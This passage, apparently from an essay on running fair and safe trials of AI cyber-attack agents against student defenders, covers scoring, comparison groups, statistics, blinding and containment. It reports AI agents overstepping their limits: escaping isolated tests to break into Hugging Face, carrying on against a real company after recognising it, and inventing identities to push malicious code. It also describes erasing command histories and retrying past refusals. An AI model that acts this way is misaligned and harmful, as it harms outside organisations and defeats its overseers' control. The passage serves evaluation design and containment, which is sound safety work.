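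If alarms have no consequences, a model can scan every machine at full speed. The test then hides any skill the model has at avoiding detection, which it would need against human defenders, and may also hide a lack of that skill. Time to first access and milestones have direct equivalents in AISI's tests, but detection and time before removal are only useful measures when defenders are watching for intruders.

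AISI went part of the way in December 2026 with a harder network, described in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), that had stronger security controls and no planted route for an attacker. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 completed runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11, according to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

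Zero Energy had software that automatically protected each machine, but it had no security team, and neither people nor AI responded to the attack (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). AISI had also disabled the models' own safeguards. Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said the results were not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team (Infosecurity Magazine, *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*). A trial with human defenders could begin to test whether a model can do so, although the defenders would be eight students rather than a professional security team.

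GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429, according to Help Net Security. Most of either model's runs would not have finished within an 11-hour event. If the organisers counted only complete takeovers, they might report that both models had failed against human defenders when they had only run out of time. The share of milestones each model reached would at least show how far it had got.

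A misconfigured router in Zero Energy let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. AISI plans to test the next version from two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. A trial also needs to separate these starting positions, because readers can't interpret the time to first access without knowing where the agent began.

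Before the trial against human defenders, researchers can run the agent against an undefended copy of the same network, with the same time limit and budget. If it reaches 7 of 8 milestones there and averages 3 of 8 against defenders, the defenders seem to have prevented about half of what it could otherwise do. But if it reaches only 2 of 8 without defenders, a score of 2 against a blue team doesn't show that the team stopped it. The undefended run also shows whether the network is too easy. Once several models reach every milestone, as both Astra models effectively did, only time and cost can distinguish them.

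### One score or two ledgers

A serious argument for using only the competition's full score is that removing parts of it changes how the defenders behave, and so what the agent faces. Defenders who know that only intrusions count will disconnect their systems, and if only detection counts, they will spend the day hunting for intruders and let the web shop fail.

The full score also allows comparison with people. Anthropic says it entered Claude in competitions designed for humans partly because it could measure the model directly against students and professionals. A list of milestones has no comparable record of human results.

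Designers can keep those incentives by separating the defenders' score from the attack measures. The defenders compete on the complete score, with service points, injects, penalties, the cap, recovery charges and credit for reports. Researchers calculate the attack measures from the logs, without using any part of the defenders' score.

The previous example of two teams with equal totals shows what the separate ledger adds. The team facing agent X had lost 10% of its service points and the team facing agent Y had lost half. With ten equally weighted services over 11 hours and no extra deductions, those losses are 11 and 55 service-hours. The research ledger for the same teams might look like this:

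| Measure | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first access | 20 minutes | 6 hours |
| Milestones reached | 7 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Time access was held | 9 hours | 40 minutes |
| Attributed downtime | 1 of 11 service-hours lost | 4 of 55 service-hours lost |
| Intrusions detected | 5 of 12 | 2 of 2 |
| Intrusions correctly described | 3 of 12 | 2 of 2 |

The team defending against agent Y did most of the damage to itself, and agent X is plainly the stronger attacker. If the research ledger had shown that agent Y caused 50 of the 55 lost hours, Y would have been the greater threat to a company that sells online.

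The attacker's results depend partly on how the defenders are scored, because points affect what the defenders do. If rebuilding a server loses them few points, teams will wipe servers often and the agent will hold access for less time. A team that has reached the cap on penalties has little reason to chase intruders, so the agent may stay longer. Trials with different penalties are therefore not comparable, even if the researchers define every attack measure in the same way. Researchers should keep the defenders' scoring rules the same for every agent, publish them and note when each team reached its cap.

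The agent also needs a fixed objective. An agent told to lower the defenders' score will probably attack services, while one told to reach the milestones has reason to avoid detection. Unless every agent gets the same instructions, the research ledger will partly measure differences in the instructions.

Professional defenders may care more about beating an AI system than about the competition's points, whatever the organisers tell them. They would then neglect injects and services to keep the agent out, and the two ledgers would not have preserved the incentives. If uptime and inject completion both fall well below what similar teams managed in a practice event, the researchers should report the result as a test against a company that had let its normal business slip.

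Keeping a second ledger also takes work. If each of ten teams has 12 separate outages and two judges spend ten minutes on each, attribution alone takes 40 hours of judges' time. They can do it after the event, and software can sort the outages that clearly match an entry in the change log. The judges can also use the verified events to set the defenders' penalties, so they don't have to check findings twice.

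Sponsors and journalists will still want one number. Averaging the measures would bring back the problem of choosing weights, so it is better to pick a lead measure before the trial and publish the others beside it. The share of milestones reached is probably the best choice, because researchers can compare it directly with the undefended run. However, it understates the harm done by an agent that steals little but breaks a lot, so attributed downtime is a better lead measure for a trial concerned mainly with sabotage.

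## Running the trial fairly and safely

If an AI agent reaches 5 of 8 milestones against a student team, that result means little without a comparison, because four professional attackers might have reached 7 against the same students, or only 2. Designers should choose their comparison groups first, because that choice determines how many teams, attackers and networks they need.

### Comparison groups

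| Group | Who attacks | What the group is for |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | Agents with a fixed objective. People start them, stop them and repair faulty equipment | Shows what the agent can do without skilled help |
| AI guided by a human | Agents and a person who directs and corrects them | Shows, next to AI alone, how much the guide adds |
| Human attackers alone | An experienced crew with its usual tools and no AI | Shows how dangerous the defenders would find skilled people |
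| No attack | Nobody | Shows how many outages and false alarms the defenders produce by themselves |

People guided all the AI attacks on student teams in 2025 and 2026. To show that agents alone are as dangerous as professionals, a trial would need to compare agents working alone with professionals working without AI. To show that AI makes human attackers more dangerous, it would need to compare professionals working with and without AI.

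Human attackers who don't use AI are becoming harder to find. At the 2026 Pacific Rim regional, two red-team members who had watched Qweary's agents at work bought Claude subscriptions on the spot with their own credit cards. Staff should therefore supply the human attackers' computers and check that those machines can't reach an AI service. The human attackers also need as much preparation time as the people who set up the agent, because custom malware takes time to write. Alex Levinson, one of the leaders of the national red team, says in a New York Times report reprinted by The Star that attackers are expected to bring custom malware the students have never seen.

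Teams in the no-attack group should hear only that an attack may come at any time. If they knew nobody would attack, they would make fewer hurried changes and cause fewer outages. This group needs as many students and staff as the others, so a small trial may have to settle for a quiet period at the start of each session instead.

### Whether defenders may use AI

The organisers of the 2026 Western regional let student teams use Claude, but the national rules give a trial designer little guidance. The 2026 NCCDC rules, still the latest, don't mention AI. Their limits on websites and scripts might let a student paste a log into a free chatbot, but would forbid writing a script that sent the same log to the same model. The Northeast Collegiate Cyber Defense League's handbook for its 2026 regional follows the national rules and adds nothing about AI.

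Some other hacking contests have made a clear choice about AI. LakeCTF's *The no-LLM policy* bans all generative AI, including a code editor's automatic suggestions, partly because beginners lose the motivation to learn when their rivals get answers from a chatbot. UMassCTF created an "Old Fashioned" division in 2026 after AI agents began solving the easy and medium puzzles. Some teams had been using agents reluctantly, to keep up.

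Both contests are protecting students' learning, but a trial is meant to estimate how well a company could resist an agent. Banning AI assistants from defence would probably make the agent look more dangerous than it is. Teams should therefore be able to use the same assistant for defence as for injects, with the same budget for every team. The assistant's accounts should stay off the network under attack, since an attacker at the Western regional stole the students' Claude conversations.

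The assistant should answer questions and draft documents but not run commands on the servers. If it can change firewalls and restart services, the trial partly measures one AI system against another. Designers who want to study that can add a separate group whose assistant can run commands.

### Assigning the attackers

Every attacker at the Western regional could attack every team, and the red team's lead could raise or lower the pressure on particular teams. Qweary had expected about ten attackers, but about 30 took part over the two days. Teams could also bargain. One team whose machines were locked by ransomware (a program that makes files unusable until the victim pays) got them back in exchange for squats.

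This is fine for a student event, but in a trial, researchers could not tell whether a team's services stayed up because the team defended them well, because the attackers were busy elsewhere, or because someone had asked the attackers to ease off.

The national final gave each team its own two to four attackers, which makes it easier to trace results to particular attackers. But some teams faced twice as many attackers as others, and the red team released one piece of malware on every network. The attackers' hours varied too. On the second day, one of Qweary's colleagues took an hour off while the students' name lookup was down.

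A trial should use fixed attack crews of equal size and randomly assign each one a team to attack. Every attacker, human or AI, should have the same hours, objective, starting information and starting access. Crews shouldn't share passwords or ways into the networks with each other, and nobody should ask them to go easier on a struggling team.

Equal pressure doesn't require equal numbers of commands, because speed is one of the agent's advantages. Researchers should still record how many commands each attacker ran, which machines it tried and when it was idle. If the records show that a crew of three worked only nine of its 15 person-hours in a five-hour session, and the agent did better, the missing six hours may be part of the reason.

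### Limits on money, agents and help

Each run of the agent needs a spending cap, set in both tokens and dollars because prices change. A cap that is too low makes a capable agent look weak. Designers can base the cap on the runs against an undefended copy of the network. If the median run there cost $150, a cap of $300 would leave room for the extra work that defenders cause. Researchers should record when an agent reaches its cap, since anything it fails to do after that is a result of the budget.

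The trial also needs a limit on how many agents the attacker can run at once. Anthropic used as many as 32 to defend one network at the national final, and an attacker with 32 could try far more machines at once than one with four. Designers who can't decide on a limit can test two, but they will need more teams.

For the group without a guide, the rules should list what people may do, such as restoring a lost connection or restarting a crashed program from its saved state. Any advice about the attack counts as guidance. If someone gives a hint anyway, researchers should report it and publish the results with and without that run.

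The trial's rules should also cover delays. In a 2025 puzzle contest, an Anthropic researcher started Claude 32 minutes late. It finished 30th of 161 teams, and Anthropic calculated that it would have come 22nd if it had started on time. Both figures are useful, but a trial's designers should decide beforehand which one counts as the result.

The model, its instructions and its tools should stay the same until the last run is finished. Between the two days of the national final, Qweary used what he had learned to rewrite his agents' instructions. That is sensible for an attacker, but in a trial the researchers would be testing a different system each day.

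### Two attackers on two networks

Student teams vary widely in experience. If five teams face the agent and five others face human crews, one unusually strong team can change the result. Designers can reduce this problem by having every team face both kinds of attacker and comparing each team's results against the two.

The team needs a different network for each attacker, because by the second day it would know the first network's weaknesses. The order of the attackers also matters, because students can improve with practice. Suppose any attacker, human or AI, would reach five milestones against a team on its first day and four on its second. If every team faced the agent first, the agent would appear to be one milestone better than the humans. If half the teams faced the humans first, the agent and the humans would each average 4.5.

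This arrangement works for ten teams. Staff draw lots to decide which teams go in each row.

| Teams | First day | Second day |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | AI on network 1 | Humans on network 2 |
| 3 | Humans on network 1 | AI on network 2 |
| 2 | AI on network 2 | Humans on network 1 |
| 2 | Humans on network 2 | AI on network 1 |

Five of the ten teams face the agent first, and the agent attacks each network five times. Six teams start on network 1 and four on network 2, a small imbalance that using eight or twelve teams would avoid. Five human crews are enough, because each attacks one team a day and switches to the other network on the second day. Crews of three would need 15 people in total. The crews must not exchange notes overnight, and staff should clear the agent's notes after every run.

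The two networks should be about equally difficult, which the designers can check in the pilot, and the two sessions should be the same length. The two days of the Northeast competition in 2026 lasted six and five hours, so a trial couldn't copy that timetable exactly.

Balancing the order doesn't remove every effect of the first day. Students who lose control of everything on Friday may arrive discouraged on Saturday, which would favour whoever attacks second. Researchers can check for this by looking at the first day's results alone, although that leaves only five teams in each group.

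### What ten teams can show

The simplest analysis is a sign test. For each team, researchers record whether the agent or the human crew reached more milestones, then count the wins for each attacker. If the two attackers were equal, each would be as likely as the other to win against any given team. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the one observed, in either direction. Researchers often treat a p-value below 0.05 as evidence of a real difference.

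Ten teams can fall on two sides in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely patterns. Eight or more teams fall on one particular side in 45 + 10 + 1 = 56 of these. Counting both sides doubles this to 112, so the probability is 112 ÷ 1,024, or about 0.11.

| Teams on the same side | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 0.34 |
| 8 of 10 | 0.11 |
| 9 of 10 | 0.02 |
| 10 of 10 | 0.002 |

An agent that does better than the human crews against eight of ten teams therefore falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, but that doesn't show the two are equal. If the agent truly had an 80% chance of doing better against any given team, it would get the nine wins it needs at a ten-team event only about 38% of the time. With 20 teams, where 15 wins are enough, the chance rises to about 80%.

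Ties weaken the sign test because it ignores tied teams, and both attackers will often reach the same number of milestones on a scale of 0 to 8. If two of the ten teams produce ties, the same attacker would have to do better against all eight others for a significant result, because seven of eight gives p = 0.07.

Testing many measures makes a misleading result more likely. With six unrelated measures, there would be about a 12% chance that at least one showed a nine-to-one split by luck. The measures in a trial are related, so the real figure would be different, but the risk is a good reason to choose the lead measure before the first session.

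Even if the agent won all ten comparisons, the result would apply only to one version of one agent, two networks and five human crews. Each crew supplies two of the ten comparisons, so one weak crew could give the agent two wins, and the true p-value is probably somewhat higher than the one in the table. A fair report of one event would give all ten pairs of results and describe them as a comparison with those crews. A claim about human attackers in general needs a second event with different people.

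### Judges who don't know the attacker

The judges should not know which attacker a team faced, because a judge who expects the AI to be impressive may accept a doubtful finding from it that he would reject from a student. The Northeast regional competition bars its chief judge from having ties to any competing school, and a trial should also exclude anyone tied to the company that built the agent.

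Judges could recognize an agent even with names removed from the evidence, because its commands may arrive faster than anyone can type. Staff who take no part in judging can convert every event to the same form, listing the time, machine, account and change. After grading, each judge can guess which attacker was involved. If the guesses are right much more than half the time, the judges could tell the attackers apart, and the researchers should report that.

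Defenders should not know whether an attacker is a human or an AI either, since they might try to trick an agent with false messages or give up sooner against a famous model. At the Western regional, the red team worked on a stage, and students made eye contact with the person who had just broken their service. A trial should keep all attackers out of sight. Students will still have suspicions, so they too can record a guess at the end of each day.

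The people who run the agent have to know which attacks are the AI's, so they should have no contact with the judges or the defenders. The person who analyses the results can work with the labels A and B until the calculations are finished.

### Records that attackers can't erase

An experienced attacker deletes his command history from each machine, and Qweary tried to make his agents do the same. The trial therefore has to send its records, as they are made, to storage that no attacker can reach. Besides the change log, the records should cover the agent's instructions and replies, its spending, every human intervention and the network traffic. The moderators in each room can note events that the computers don't record, such as a team stopping work because of an argument.

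Logging can also fail or cause damage. When the logging connection failed at the Western regional, staff gave the attackers direct access to the model until they could fix it overnight. A trial should instead pause until logging works again. At the national final, one student team recorded every packet of network traffic, which helped Qweary fill a server's disk and keep a service down for most of the second day. Designers should test their logging at full load and keep the logs off the machines that students have to defend.

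### Refusals are results

Models sometimes refuse to attack. When one of Qweary's sessions at the Western regional refused everything, he ended it and started another with the same instructions. At the final, agents refused when told only to attack the simulated water plant, but agents that came across it during their work and were told it was a simulation were willing to attack it.

If an operator keeps restarting the model until it agrees, its refusals can disappear from the results. A model that refused 30% of the time would agree at least once in three attempts 97% of the time, if each attempt were independent. A real attacker would also try again, so a trial can allow retries, but it should set their number and wording in advance and record every attempt.

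Suppose the agent refuses outright in three runs of ten and averages five milestones in the other seven. Counting each refusal as zero gives an average of 3.5, which better estimates what someone with an ordinary account would achieve if they gave up after a refusal. The average of five is a better measure of what the model can do when it doesn't refuse, although those seven runs may have been easier in some way. Researchers should publish both averages.

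The model's provider can also block an account, as it did with Qweary's overnight during the final until he completed a form about his work. Designers should get the provider's written approval well before the event, with a list of the safeguards that will be active. If the provider still blocks an account, researchers should record this separately from the model's own refusals.

### Agents that reached real systems

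In 2026, three organisations disclosed that AI agents in their cyber security tests had acted against real people or companies.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the first of these cases to become public, in which agents got around the controls on an isolated test in July and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, and the staff on call traced it to the test but said there was no need to stop the test. The intrusion into Hugging Face began two weeks later.

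The disclosure led Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, Claude gained access to the real systems of three organisations. The instructions said there was no internet access, but there was, because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing company. In one test, the invented target shared its name with a real company's website, and Claude attacked the real company in four runs. Each time, it eventually recognised that the system was real but carried on.

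The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave agents internet access so that they could download tools, and it switched off the developers' filters against cyber attacks. Its *Incident Report*, published in August, lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent invented several identities to persuade the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

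Nine of those ten runs used Anthropic's Mythos 5, about one in five of the 43 runs with that model. The runs weren't independent, because some agents reused accounts that earlier agents had left behind. Even so, a trial with ten runs of a similar model and an open connection would carry a serious risk.

### Containment

A statement in the agent's instructions can't replace a barrier, and Anthropic's case shows that the statement may also be false. Before each session, staff should try to reach the internet from every machine, including the scoring engine, the students' computers and any part of the network that runs in a commercial cloud. The invented company should use domain names that end in .test or .example, which nobody can register.

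Most powerful models run on their developers' servers, so the agent needs one outside connection. The program that talks to the model can run on a separate computer from the one that carries out the attack, with an allowlist that blocks every destination except the model's address. OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a shared internal service that had its own connection, so staff have to check what each permitted service can reach. OpenAI now places two independent layers of network controls around its high-risk tests so that a single failure won't let an agent out.

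These requirements conflict with the competition's rules, which let students use public websites. If an agent takes over a student's computer, it gets that computer's internet access too.

| Activity | Student competition | Trial with an AI attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Looking things up | Students use free public websites | Students use separate computers that have no link to the network under attack |
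| Updating software | Students download updates from public sites | Staff fill an internal store beforehand and disconnect it from the internet |
| Playing from campus | Students connect from their own school | Students see a remote screen and can't pass files or traffic through it |
| Writing to customers | Volunteers play the customers | Volunteers do the same, and messages can't leave the simulation |

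Someone also has to watch the agent while it works. AISI's agents began acting outside their task on 25 July, and general security monitoring caught one of them on 28 July. Staff then stopped every run within an hour. Software can flag any attempt to reach a destination that isn't on the allowed list, and a person should read the agent's commands as they appear.

One person on each shift should have the authority to stop the trial without asking anyone. That person should have no stake in the result, and a second person should approve any restart. OpenAI now expects staff to pause a test if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. A trial can be stricter, because a false alarm would delay it by only a few minutes. If the agent contacts anything outside the network, the person on duty should stop the trial before investigating.

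Switching off the model doesn't stop the programs it has installed. At the national final, a program left by Qweary's agents kept running on its own until the last second. Stopping the attack therefore also requires cutting the network's connections. Staff should pause every team at once, so that no team gets extra time for repairs or can tell from the pause that it is facing the AI. They should freeze the machines overnight for the same reason, and erase them once the researchers have copied the records.

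The agent should get accurate instructions and be allowed to give up. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks its agents discussed on an unauthorised message board were among 198 that no model had solved. In some of AISI's runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't finish the task without going outside its scope. Designers should confirm that an attacker can reach every milestone inside the network, list the systems and people the agent may target, and accept "I can't get any further" as an end to a run.

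A first trial is safer with a model that keeps its ordinary safeguards. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what happened in its tests. The trial's results would understate what the model could do without safeguards, but if students are taking part, the organizers should show that containment works before anyone removes them.

### Checklist

Before the event:

- Choose the comparison groups, the lead measure and the analysis, and publish them.
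- Pilot both networks and confirm that an attacker can reach every milestone.
- Draw lots for the order of attackers and networks.
- Fix the model version, instructions, spending cap, number of agents and permitted help.
- Give every blue team the same AI assistant, or ban AI for all of them.
- Get written approval from the model's provider and from everyone the agent may target.
- Test every machine for internet access, and test the logging at full load.
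- Name the people who can stop the trial and those who can approve a restart.
- Rehearse a stop.

During play:

- Keep attackers out of the defenders' sight.
- Record each attacker's working time, commands, spending and outside help.
- Record every refusal, retry and account block.
- Watch the agent's commands and the network's outgoing traffic.
- Stop the agent at the first contact with an outside system.
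- Pause play if the logging or monitoring fails.

Afterwards:

- Save the records, then erase the networks.
- Have judges grade the evidence without knowing the attacker, and ask them to guess.
- Compare the two attackers within each team, and report ties.
- Publish every team's results, including runs that crashed, refused or ended early.
- Tell any outside person or organisation that the agent contacted.
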